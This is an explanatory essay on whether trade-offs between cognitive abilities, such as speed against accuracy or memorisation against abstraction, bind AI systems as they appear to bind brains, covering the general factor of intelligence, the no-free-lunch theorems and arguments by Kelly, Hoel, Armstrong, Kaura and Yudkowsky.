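# Trade-offs between cognitive abilities, and whether they apply to AI systems

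## What a trade-off between abilities is, and how to recognise one

A trade-off between cognitive abilities exists when a mind can get better at one thing only by getting worse at another. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have proposed many, such as between answering quickly and answering accurately, between holding a thought steady and updating it, and between remembering every example and grasping the rule behind them. If every mind faces such trade-offs, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that gets better at mathematics should get worse at something else. But if the trade-offs seen in people and animals come from the way brains evolved, AI systems may avoid them and improve at many things at once.

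Some people expect trade-offs between abilities in every mind, and cite chimpanzees that recall briefly flashed numerals very well, savants (people who combine a disability with one outstanding skill), and mathematical theorems about learning. Others think machines are exempt because the trade-offs come from skulls, calories and evolutionary history, none of which a computer has. Testing either view requires a stricter definition of "trade-off" than the everyday one, which seems to cover any mind that is strong in one area and weak in another.

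### Abilities, budgets and frontiers

An ability is how well a system does on some class of tasks, such as recognising faces or solving equations. *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) defines good performance as producing the intended output for a given input, which applies equally to brains and programs. A budget is the resources a system has to divide among its abilities. A brain's budget includes neurons, energy and time, while a program's includes memory, computation and the data it learns from.

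On a chart with face recognition scores along the bottom and arithmetic scores up the side, each way of building and training a system within a fixed budget can be plotted as a dot. The frontier is the upper-right edge of this cloud of dots, and it shows the best arithmetic score achievable at each level of face recognition. A system inside the cloud can improve at one ability, or both, with no loss. Where the frontier slopes downward, a system on it can get better at one ability only by getting worse at the other. The steepness of the slope is the number of arithmetic points lost for one more point of face recognition. A larger budget moves the whole frontier outward. If a single design achieves the highest possible score on both tests, the frontier has a square corner instead of a slope, and the two abilities don't trade off at that budget.

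Two abilities trade off when, with all resources fixed and well used, one can improve only if the other worsens. In *Trade-offs (and constraints) in organismal biology*, Garland, Downs and Ives treat a trade-off as the mechanism that forces one trait down as another goes up. A tendency for one trait to be low where another is high is at most a result of that mechanism. They add that a limited resource forces a choice only on an organism that is using all of it. An animal that is active only by day near the equator has about twelve hours of light. If it can meet its needs in far less time, it can forage for longer without spending less time on its nest. The same is true of a brain or a computer program with unused resources.

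Del Giudice and Crespi use "trade-off" more broadly, to also include conflicts between how well a system performs and the resources it uses, such as time. By their definition, "more accurate but slower" is a trade-off even if nobody scores speed as an ability. In the narrower sense, taking longer to get a better answer is a trade-off between abilities only when answering quickly is itself one of the things the system has to be good at.

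### Unevenness and damage

Unevenness, usually called "jaggedness" in discussions of AI, means being strong at some tasks and weak at others, whatever the reason. Someone who speaks excellent French but no Korean may be uneven because they never studied Korean, not because learning French left less capacity for it. In that case, Korean lessons would improve their Korean without affecting their French. This suggests testing for a trade-off by training the weak ability, holding other conditions constant, and measuring whether the strong ability changes.

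Limited training time can still make two abilities trade off. If the learner has a thousand hours in total and uses all of them, each hour spent on French is an hour not spent on Korean. With another thousand hours, the learner could study Korean without giving up any French. A claim that two abilities trade off is therefore incomplete without a stated training budget.

Damage is a fault that harms one ability without improving another. Brains contain modules, clusters of densely connected cells that specialise in particular tasks, and Del Giudice and Crespi note that a system may lose a task completely when the module for it fails. A stroke patient who can no longer recognise faces has gained no other ability in return. On the chart, the dot has moved straight to the left, into the interior, and a repair would move it back without reducing the other ability. A single case isn't enough to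 identify a trade-off, because a person with a remarkable strength and a serious deficit looks the same whether the strength caused the deficit, a fault caused it, or the person never practised. Evidence for a trade-off has to include a gain and some reason to think that the gain depended on the loss.

### Where trade-offs come from

Claims about machines mostly concern artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI. A network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as the next word, through many multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are called parameters, and they are set by training. The training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained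 network on narrower data or goals, such as turning a general text model into a medical assistant. Developers have made networks more capable in large part by enlarging them and training them on more data. OpenAI's first GPT language model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. Brains don't grow like this, so it matters a great deal whether a given trade-off depends on the size of the budget.

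Some trade-offs are accidents of biology. In an example from Garland and colleagues, high levels of testosterone can increase growth, muscle mass and aggression, but they also increase parasitism and reduce paternal care. Muscle mass and paternal care don't have to be linked, but they are because one molecule happens to act on many tissues. In turtles, the opening of the pelvis appears to limit the width of the eggs, and the same bones are also used for walking. If two mental abilities conflicted only because they depended on the same brain chemical, there would be no reason to expect the conflict in a machine. Machines could have accidental trade-offs of their own because of how engineers build them, but engineers can change the design.

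Other trade-offs come from limited resources, such as energy. *Non-equilibrium landscape and flux reveal the stability-flexibility-energy tradeoff in working memory* describes a model of working memory, the small amount of information that a mind holds and uses over seconds. The model circuit has to protect a stored item against random noise but also let a new stimulus replace it. Versions that used little energy became more flexible only with an obvious loss of robustness. Versions with stronger inhibition between groups of cells used more energy, but stayed flexible without losing much robustness. A machine with this kind of trade-off should show it when its size, data and training are fixed and fully used. As those grow, both abilities can improve from one generation of systems to the next. Researchers would therefore see the trade-off if they compared networks of equal size, but miss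 it if they compared small networks with large ones.

The third possible source is mathematical necessity. The simplest case is two tasks that require different answers to the same input. Suppose a program is given the numbers 2 and 4 and must supply the next one. In one task the rule is "add two" and the answer is 6; in the other the rule is "double" and the answer is 8. If nothing in the input indicates which rule applies, the program's success rates on the two tasks can't add up to more than 100 per cent, however many parameters it has. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory are the best-known results of this kind. A trade-off with this source should appear in every machine at every size, and only a change in the task, such as a hint about the rule, would remove it.

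A trade-off that comes from a limited budget, such as a shortage of data, can look like a mathematical law. In the bias-variance trade-off from statistics, a flexible model follows its data closely but is easily swayed by noise, while a simple model is steadier but wrong in a systematic way. Del Giudice and Crespi point out that the same holds for human concepts. Someone who classifies a new object by comparing it with every remembered example makes judgements that vary with the examples they happened to see. Someone who compares it with an average of those examples makes steadier judgements but has larger built-in errors. The mathematics is real, and it seems to set memorisation (storing particular items) against abstraction (keeping what they share). But noise matters less as examples accumulate, so a learner with plenty of data can be flexible and lose less steadiness.

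A trade-off can also be unavoidable for one part of a system but not for the whole. A lever can be built for speed or for force, but no lever can maximise both. An animal with two limbs can have one built for each. Mammals seem to have done something similar for responding to danger. Del Giudice and Crespi describe a fast, inaccurate circuit through the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, that triggers fear at once, and a slower, more accurate one through the cortex. Having both circuits gives the animal both speed and accuracy, but it has to maintain a second circuit and choose between the two when they disagree. So a proof that one component can't do two things well doesn't show that a larger mind can't do both.

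### Why people's test scores rise together

Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the scores correlate positively. (A correlation runs from −1, where one score always falls as the other rises, through 0 to +1, where they rise in step.) If abilities had to compete for a shared budget, one might expect negative correlations instead. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) summarises the largest check on Spearman's finding, John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 studies from the twentieth century. The tests correlated positively in all of them, even in data from researchers who had denied that general intelligence exists.

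Psychologists use such correlations to calculate a general factor, usually written *g*, which is the single statistical dimension that accounts for as much as possible of the variation across all the tests. In Carroll's data it accounted for around 40 per cent, sometimes more. For comparison, a single dimension captures exactly 40 per cent of the variation across ten tests if every pair of tests correlates at one third. That is a substantial share, but more than half of the variation still comes from narrower skills, such as memory or verbal ability, from the particular test, and from measurement error. The underlying correlations are also less uniform than a single factor might suggest. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual with group intelligence, notes that tables of correlations between intelligence test items often contain low, zero and even negative values.

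The cause of the general factor is unknown, as Deary and colleagues say. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares three explanations. There may be one underlying cause, such as the speed or quality of the brain as a whole. Or any two tests may draw on some of the same basic processes, so that their scores overlap. Or abilities may help one another to grow, as vocabulary helps reasoning. Even weak help of this kind can produce a sizeable correlation. In the simplest version of the model, there are two abilities, and each settles at its own natural limit plus a fraction *M* of the other's level. If the two limits are equally variable and unrelated, the correlation between the abilities is 2*M*/(1 + *M*²), or about 0.38 when *M* is 0.2.

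Some direct evidence suggests that abilities help each other develop. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary, which is the opposite of a trade-off. But the study covers only one pair of abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues also observe that all the correlations between abilities can be positive even when some of the links between them are negative, so a few real conflicts could go unnoticed.

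### How a trade-off hides behind a positive correlation

Biologists had found the same puzzle in animals. An egg takes energy that the mother could have used for her own survival, yet in many populations the mothers with the most eggs are also the healthiest. In 1986 van Noordwijk and de Jong distinguished between how many resources each individual acquires and how it allocates them. Allocation creates the trade-off, but differences in acquisition can hide it. Similarly, money spent on a house can't be spent on a car, but people with big houses tend to have expensive cars because they have more money.

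A small example shows the size of the effect. Six individuals each divide their own budget between abilities A and B, and each unit adds one point to the ability it is spent on. Two of them have 10 units, two have 20 and two have 40. In each pair, one puts 60 per cent into A and the other puts in 40 per cent.

| Individual | Budget | Share to A | Ability A | Ability B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
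| 1 | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 40 | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| 6 | 40 | 40% | 16 | 24 |

Among individuals with the same budget, the correlation between A and B is −1, because every point gained in one is a point lost in the other. Across all six individuals, it is about +0.69. A tester who saw only the scores would find a fairly strong general factor and might wrongly conclude that A and B don't compete.

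The sign of the correlation depends on whether the budgets or the splits vary more. When A and B are equally variable, as they are here, the correlation equals (*S* − *D*)/(*S* + *D*), where *S* is the variance of the total A + B and *D* is the variance of the difference A − B. The totals are the budgets, and their variance is about 155.6, while the variance of the differences is only 28, so the correlation is positive. With budgets of 18, 20 and 22 and the same splits, the correlation over all six would be about −0.72, which would reveal the trade-off.

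The geneticist David Houle applied this reasoning to the general factor in a chapter of the Novartis Foundation's *The Nature of Intelligence* (2000), where he remarked that he knew of nobody who championed trade-offs among mental abilities. In his model, some genes affect acquisition, some affect allocation, and some affect a single trait. Differences in acquisition make all the correlations positive. Differences confined to single traits, which resemble unevenness, leave the correlations weak. Differences in allocation make some correlations positive and others negative. Houle reproduces a theoretical life history with five traits, in which all the variation comes from trade-offs. Five of the ten correlations are negative, three are positive and two are zero. Two traits that both decrease when a third increases will rise and fall together. So when there are more than two abilities, a positive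 correlation between a particular pair is weak evidence against trade-offs, even among individuals with equal budgets.

Damage can also produce a general factor. Houle and colleagues shielded fruit flies from natural selection for 44 generations so that harmful mutations built up, and found that all the correlations among their measures of survival and reproduction were positive. This is probably because most genes support basic functions that everything else depends on. It is not known whether human test scores rise together because people differ in something like a budget, in accumulated faults, or in neither.

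Del Giudice and Crespi apply the same logic to cognition. Stronger incentives to answer quickly make people less accurate, so speed and accuracy conflict within a person. Across people, the negative correlation between them can weaken or reverse, because some people process information faster and can be both quicker and more accurate. Similarly, better signalling between neurons takes more energy, yet people with higher intelligence scores tend to use less energy on easy problems. This is probably because their nerve fibres have better insulation, which both improves the signal and saves energy.

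All of this shows only that trade-offs could be hidden, not that they exist, and it could be used to explain away any positive correlation. The way to find out is to intervene. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) pooled 58 experimental and 20 observational estimates from birds. Parents that naturally laid more eggs survived better, but when researchers added chicks to a nest, the parents survived worse. Van Noordwijk and de Jong's argument predicts this pattern, but the cost was small and became noticeable mainly when the extra chicks pushed parents beyond what their species normally raises. This explains the paper's title, since a trade-off can exist at the extremes and still hardly matter in the range where animals live.

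Without an experiment, the next best method is to compare individuals with equal budgets. Dividing each score by the individual's total is not a substitute, because it can produce negative correlations between unrelated abilities. Garland and colleagues found such correlations when they generated three unrelated sets of random numbers and converted them into shares of their sum. If three shares always add up to one and vary equally, their correlations must average −0.5, whatever the scores measure.

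Researchers have extracted general factors from the test scores of AI systems too, and a mix of small and large systems can mislead just as the six individuals do. Nobody can raise two people with identical brains and teach one of them more arithmetic and less reading, but a developer can train two networks with the same number of parameters on the same amount of data, change only the mixture of data, and see which abilities each one loses.

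## The case that every mind must give up one ability to gain another

Several writers have argued that training of this kind must make a network worse at something, whatever its size and data. Some of their reasons come from evolution and engineering, and others from a set of theorems about learning.

### No ladder of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argued against the idea of a ladder of intelligence, with small animals near the bottom, people higher up, and AI about to pass them. In his view, intelligence combines many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and each species has its own mixture. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly knows of no evidence that a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla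 could be ranked by intelligence. He also doesn't think human minds are general-purpose, because they evolved to keep one species alive on one planet.

Kelly then applies an engineer's rule to all minds: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." He says a mind built to do everything would be like a Swiss-army knife, passable at many jobs but very good at none. He compares this to the industrial revolution, which after two hundred years has produced machines that beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine that beats an average person at everything physical.

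Intelligence may well have many dimensions, but that doesn't show that gaining on one means losing on another. Even with a hundred dimensions, one design could be best on all of them. A squirrel is good at remembering where its acorns are and bad at deduction, but Kelly gives no reason to think that the first causes the second. And the lack of an all-purpose machine may only mean that few customers want one.

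### The argument from evolution

In a 2017 essay, later republished on The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel gave a reason to expect conflict between abilities. He considered a hypothetical organism that is fitter than every existing species in that species' own environment. It would have to stand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal known for surviving extreme conditions) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Nobody could build such an organism, even though it is easy to define. Hoel thinks a mutation that helps in one environment will often, and perhaps always, hurt in others.

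He believes the same is true of minds, and that adapting a brain or a network to one kind of problem makes it worse at another. No single network, he wrote, could play perfect Go, spot two matching pixels in a screen of noise, bluff at poker and factor enormous numbers. Even if someone built a mind that was fairly good at everything, he argued, specialists would outcompete it at each task because they could give up ability at the others. Hoel thought this was already happening in 2017, with narrow programs replacing people, who are generalists.

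Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make a more recent version of the case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that specialisation results from limited resources, competing goals and environments that reward only a few skills, not from an accident of biology. AI developers face all three conditions, and customers will drop a system that is too expensive or too inaccurate at the job they need. The paper argues that an AI that both does laundry and predicts protein structures is unlikely to predict them as well as a system that does nothing else.

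Goldfeder and colleagues allow one exception. The combined system could keep up if it developed specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. This concedes a lot, because one mind with room for both parts could match both specialists. They also want the field to aim for a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, so they don't expect trade-offs to leave people permanently ahead at anything.

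Biologists have tested whether specialists perform better. An animal that eats many foods has to process more cues and remember more, so an animal that eats only one should make fewer mistakes with that food. Several studies, mainly of insects, support this, but Del Giudice and Crespi call the evidence "not unequivocal". They add that, according to theoretical models, this kind of specialisation may evolve only under particular conditions, such as when mistakes do little harm.

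### A model in which specialists win

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) worked out what would have to be true for specialists to outperform generalists. He gave each mind a score from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and defined its power as the product of the three scores. Multiplying favours balanced minds, since one very low score greatly reduces the product. He then supposed that the first three minds below take equal effort to build.

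| Mind | Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Extreme specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| Two extreme specialists, badly joined | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |
| Two extreme specialists, perfectly joined | 100, 100, 5 | 50,000 |

The extreme specialist is the most powerful of the three, even though the formula favours balance. Armstrong also assumed that different kinds of intelligence are hard to connect, so joining a social specialist to a spatial one produces the fourth mind, which is weaker than either alone. If the two could work together with no loss, as in the last row, the result would be twenty times as powerful as either. The case for specialists therefore depends on how well separate abilities can be connected inside one mind. Armstrong offered his figures only as a possibility, and he remained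 convinced that general intelligence is possible.

A commenter on the post asked why evolution hadn't already filled the world with specialists if they are so much better. People took up chemical engineering and programming before any species evolved a mind specialised for either. Armstrong replied that evolution is a poor guide here, and that most animal minds are very specialised.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

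Hoel and Goldfeder and colleagues both cite a mathematical result that seems to settle the matter. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that search for the best option, such as the shortest delivery route, by trying one option after another. There is a finite set of options and a finite set of possible scores, and a problem is any function *f* that gives each option a score. An algorithm *a* looks at the scores so far and picks an option it hasn't tried. After *m* tries it has a list of *m* scores, *d*. The theorem is that for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

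Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where each sum runs over every possible *f*. In other words, if all problems count equally, any given list of scores is exactly as likely with one algorithm as with the other, so every measure of success based on those scores has the same average. A program that moves towards higher scores does no better on average than one that moves towards lower scores, even when the goal is to find the highest. If an algorithm beats random choice on some problems, it must do worse than random choice on the rest.

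Wolpert had proved a similar theorem in 1996 for programs that learn from examples. A small case shows how it works. Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and a rule labels each one yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. One learner always guesses that C has the same label as B, and another always guesses the opposite.

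| Rule | A | B | C | Guess "same as B" | Guess "opposite of B" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| 4 | yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| 6 | no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| 7 | no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| 8 | no | no | no | right | wrong |

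Each learner is right under four of the eight rules, or 50 per cent, and so is any other learner. If A and B are both yes, only rules 1 and 2 still fit, and they give different answers for C. No guess can be right under both rules, however large the learner, and the same problem arises in continuing the sequence 2, 4.

### Whether all rules count equally

The result depends on giving every rule the same weight. Suppose instead that the two simplest rules, "always yes" and "always no", each turn up a quarter of the time, and the other six each turn up a twelfth of the time. Then the "same as B" learner is right two-thirds of the time and the "opposite of B" learner only one-third. The first learner still fails on four rules, but those four together turn up only a third of the time.

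According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search algorithms perform equally well on average across a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the scores of any problem in the set among its options always produces another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, if the problem is to find the highest point in a landscape, shuffling the heights would put mountain peaks next to seabed, which doesn't happen in real landscapes.

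Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems strongly favour simple rules. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A million repetitions of "yes" need only a very short program, but a random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. At most about one random string in a million can be shortened by 21 binary digits or more. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many tables and image collections far below the length that random labels would need.

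Networks also seem biased toward simple rules, even outside the field they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and gave the images to a type of network designed for photographs. It predicted the labels well, although the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. They also found that the probability GPT-3 gave a number sequence fell exponentially as the formula needed to produce it got longer, and that larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did. Even untrained language models with random parameters tended to produce simple sequences.

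In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues examined an apparent trade-off. A small vision network did well on small collections of images and badly on a large one, while a bigger network did the reverse. They combined the two networks, preferring the small one's answers wherever those fitted the data. The combination did well on both sizes of collection, though it required the resources to train two networks.

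Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he never claimed that all problems are equally common, and that he weights them equally only as a tool for proofs. A preference for simple rules is an assumption about the world that logic alone can't justify. All algorithms tie again if their performance is averaged over every possible way of weighting the problems. Wolpert imagines one scientist who always picks the method that did best on data held back for testing, and another who always picks the one that did worst. Proving that the first will do better requires an assumption about the world.

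Wolpert is right about this, but the trade-off view depends on a different claim, that abilities people care about, such as mathematics and reading, conflict with each other in the world as it is. The theorems show only that any learner doing well on some rules must do badly on others, and the others can be patternless rules that hardly ever come up. A learner can therefore get better at both mathematics and reading while getting worse only at rules like these.

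Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly accepted in a public argument with LeCun in 2025 that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He still thought that brains and AI models could be extremely general. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that a mind with finite memory and time can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both can be true, because that fraction might include every task anyone wants done.

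### Hoel's looser principle

Hoel anticipated the objection about equal weights. He wrote that he didn't want to rely on the theorem itself, because it covers every possible problem without considering how likely each one is. He relies instead on a broader "No Free Lunch principle", which he thinks applies across evolution, learning and engineering, and more strongly in more varied and changeable environments.

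Part of his evidence has since weakened. In 2017 he pointed out how hard it was to get a network trained on one task to do well on another, and he cited a study in which no program did well across a set of fairly similar computer games. In a later update to the essay, he conceded that individual systems now do very well at many tasks without switching between separate modules. He also now expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

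Goldfeder and colleagues restate the principle in terms of energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task shrinks to zero. But this assumes that every task needs its own share, and skills often overlap. The teenagers and young adults with larger vocabularies, for example, also made faster gains in reasoning. And a system doesn't need to do infinitely many things to be better than people at everything people do.

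The argument establishes only that no finite mind can be perfect at everything, which is a weak claim. A reader's comment under Hoel's essay compares the argument to saying that no machine can be superhumanly fast because nothing can outrun light. Machines can be far faster than people without getting near that limit. The same reader notes that no free-lunch principle prevented people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Hoel's principle implies that there is a limit, but not how close any present mind is to it. The principle has some force for systems of a fixed size that are already trained about as well as possible, but it is little help in predicting what happens when someone builds a larger one.

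### Why evolution has not made people smarter

If small chemical changes can improve attention or memory, as the makers of "smart drugs" hope, it is strange that evolution hasn't made those changes already. Psychologists have proposed two kinds of trade-off to explain this, one within a task and the other between tasks.

Within a task, it is possible to have too much focus as well as too little. Someone picking berries finds them quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but walking to another bush takes time. Let *F*(*t*) be the total payoff from spending *t* seconds on one goal, and let *T* be the time it takes to switch. If the other goals pay about as well as this one, the best time to switch, *t*\*, is when

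*F*′(*t*\*) = *F*(*t*\*) / (*t*\* + *T*).

The left side is the current goal's rate of reward. The right side is the average rate across successive goals, including the time lost in switching. It is best to leave once the current rate falls below that average. For example, if *T* is 5 seconds and *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), the best time to leave is after about 2.9 seconds, which gives an average reward of 0.104 per second. Leaving after 1 second gives only 0.075, and staying for 10 seconds gives 0.067. Performance rises and then falls as focus increases.

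A drug that lengthens focus should therefore help people who give up too early and harm people who already have the balance right. Some trials fit this prediction. Modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only in people with lower IQs, and amphetamines helped low scorers on a word-association test but made high scorers worse. However, the formula gives the best balance only for a particular mind. If the switching time in the example falls from 5 seconds to 1, the best balance between staying and leaving shifts, and the best achievable payoff rises from 0.104 to about 0.237 per second without anything getting worse.

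The second part of the explanation is that improving one ability can have side effects on other tasks. A wider pelvis would make childbirth safer but walking less efficient, and the mind may have similar trade-offs. High doses of caffeine can cause anxiety and impair fine motor control. People with a large working memory often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore. Supporters of this explanation also cite savants and the mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky, who found faces hard to remember.

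Evolution should settle on a balance between abilities where any further shift loses more than it gains. Suppose abilities A and B share 100 units of a resource, and each ability's score is the square root of its units. With 50 units each, both score 7.07. Moving 25 units from B to A raises A by 1.59 but lowers B by 2.07. If A had started with 25 units and B with 75, the same move would have raised A by 2.07 and lowered B by only 1.59. So an enhancement is a net gain for someone whose balance is off, but a net loss for someone already at the best balance.

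This is a good reason to be suspicious of a pill that promises better memory without weakening any other ability, but it applies less well to minds in general. Evolution reached the balance that left the most descendants in past environments, and a student today might happily accept a different one. The calculation also assumes a fixed budget of 100 units, whereas with 200 units both scores could be 10.

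### Four properties of any working system

Del Giudice and Crespi provide the most general version of the trade-off view, which they mean to cover artificial systems as well as brains. They describe any system that has a function by its performance, efficiency, robustness and flexibility. Efficiency is how little time, energy and machinery the system uses. Robustness is how well it keeps working despite noise, damage and other disturbances. Flexibility is how wide a range of inputs it can handle, including new ones. Any two of these four properties can conflict.

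| Conflict | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Performance and efficiency | Looking for more options before choosing can lead to a better choice but takes time |
| Performance and robustness | Planning for the worst avoids disasters but misses good opportunities |
| Performance and flexibility | An insect that feeds on one plant may choose food more accurately than one that feeds on many |
| Efficiency and robustness | Backup parts protect against failure but are expensive to build and run |
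| Efficiency and flexibility | Practised driving takes little attention but is hard to adjust in a country that drives on the other side |
| Robustness and flexibility | A program that dismisses odd pictures of aircraft as noise will also miss new models of aircraft |

Some of these conflicts are exact. For one kind of controller, engineers can prove that every gain in stability against slow changes brings an equal loss against fast ones. A thermostat of this kind that cancels slow temperature changes extremely well will swing out of control if another heater in the room switches on and off every few minutes. Other conflicts are only tendencies. Image-recognition networks tuned for speed and accuracy can misidentify a picture when a single pixel changes, which Del Giudice and Crespi take as a sign that these networks gained performance by giving up robustness. They note that better design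 can sometimes make a system more robust with the same parts.

A system can often avoid a trade-off between two properties by giving up some of a third. For example, averaging the predictions of many different models makes the result both accurate and resistant to noise, but takes more time and memory.

The framework covers single systems with one fairly well-defined function. Del Giudice and Crespi say it doesn't directly apply when two systems with different functions compete, such as one for understanding objects and one for understanding people. A face-recognition program may therefore have a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but the framework gives no reason to expect that improving the program would reduce the arithmetic ability of a larger system that contains it.

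## The case that human trade-offs do not bind machines

In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura replied to Hoel and Kelly that human thinking is limited mainly by its biological origin. Unlike computers, brains have to find food, survive birth and win allies. Kaura agrees with Hoel and Kelly that no mind can be best at everything, but that doesn't rule out a machine that is far better than people at everything that matters for predicting and changing the world.

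### What a brain has to pay for

Kaura's first premise is that physical constraints limit human intelligence. Neurons are noisy, so the brain needs a lot of redundancy. Smaller and more tightly packed neurons seem to help people process complex information, but neurons in the cortex are already close to the size at which the random opening of channels in their membranes would set off too many false signals. A larger brain would use more energy, produce more heat and have trouble getting through the birth canal. According to *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns.

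These constraints explain why a brain has few resources, but they don't show that a machine with more resources could divide them among its abilities without conflict.

The second premise is that evolution selected people for having descendants, and only indirectly for solving problems. In a group, a likeable person can often rely on other people's intelligence instead of doing the work. Kaura takes the many biases in how people think about one another as evidence that evolution sometimes traded general reasoning for social success. Kaura then uses the no-free-lunch principle against Hoel. If every gain requires a loss, a machine can give up the abilities that only an animal needs and still have all the useful ones. The argument is good but incomplete, because a machine with no need to court a mate might still have to choose between mathematics and reading.

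Third, people's mental abilities correlate positively. Kaura thinks this contradicts Hoel's comparison of them to sliders, where raising one lowers most of the others. But differences in people's total mental resources could be hiding a trade-off.

The last premise is that a machine could switch between ways of thinking. People can do this to some extent, but if a good memory interferes with creativity, they can't turn their memory down to write a poem. A machine might be able to turn its parts on and off, or change how they interact, to suit each task, so it wouldn't have to settle on one compromise for everything. Switching has drawbacks, since the machine has to store every mode and recognise which one it needs, and it doesn't help with a task that requires two modes at once. Kaura accepts that these abilities would be hard to build.

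### Room above the human level

Kelly asked why the limit of intelligence couldn't be at the human level or only slightly above it. Kaura replies that Kelly gave no positive evidence for this, and offers some evidence against it. When people need to be accurate about something large and complicated, they put intuition aside and use formal methods, computers and written records. So there are better ways of thinking than the ones that come naturally to a brain, and a machine might use them directly.

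People also achieve very little alone. They combine what they know through language, which is slow and vague, and many of them have spent years learning the same things. In Armstrong's model, specialists' advantage depends on how hard it is to join abilities, and Kaura expects a machine to join them much better than a human community does. Despite these limits, civilisation comes fairly close to the all-conquering organism that Hoel thought impossible. People could clear a square kilometre of its tardigrades, which couldn't do the same to people.

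A machine can have the same trade-off as a person and still be better at both abilities. Suppose a person's scores on A and B can total at most 100, and a machine's can total at most 1,000. Each loses one point of B for every extra point of A. If the machine puts 850 points into A, it still has 150 left for B, which is more than the 100 a person could score on B by giving up A.

Whether real machines are in this position depends on how much larger their budgets are than those of humans and how well they use them. Kaura gives reasons to think the human level is far from the limit but doesn't estimate how far.

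### Algernon's law

Both sides can draw on the puzzle of why evolution hasn't already made people smarter. People who believe in trade-offs answer that any simple change that would make people smarter must have a drawback. People who think machines are exempt can accept this answer and ask whether a machine would have the same drawback.

In *Algernon's Law*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) proposed a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is a laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. Yudkowsky reasoned that the brain grew rapidly in recent evolutionary history and that all the major natural mutations seem to have occurred already. If one of them had greatly increased intelligence without doing harm, it would have spread. So any simple change that would still make a big difference must do some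 harm.

Each qualification in the rule leaves an exception. The rule allows small improvements and complicated ones, such as a package of changes that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another, which evolution would take ages to assemble. A change can also be bad for reproduction without being bad for the person. Yudkowsky compared the rule to Murphy's law, which an engineer should know but which is not a law of physics. By 2002, in the email *Re: improvement via evolution*, he wrote that a simple enhancement is "probably" a disadvantage.

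Yudkowsky also described a strict trade-off between abilities. He proposed stimulating part of a child's brain so that it would take over neurons from other parts, and summed up the result as "Paul gets more neurons, Peter gets less." He thought the loss might well be larger than the gain, because each part of the brain may work best at its present size. This trade-off exists because the brain has a fixed supply of neurons. Someone who builds a neural network can add neurons for one ability without taking any from another.

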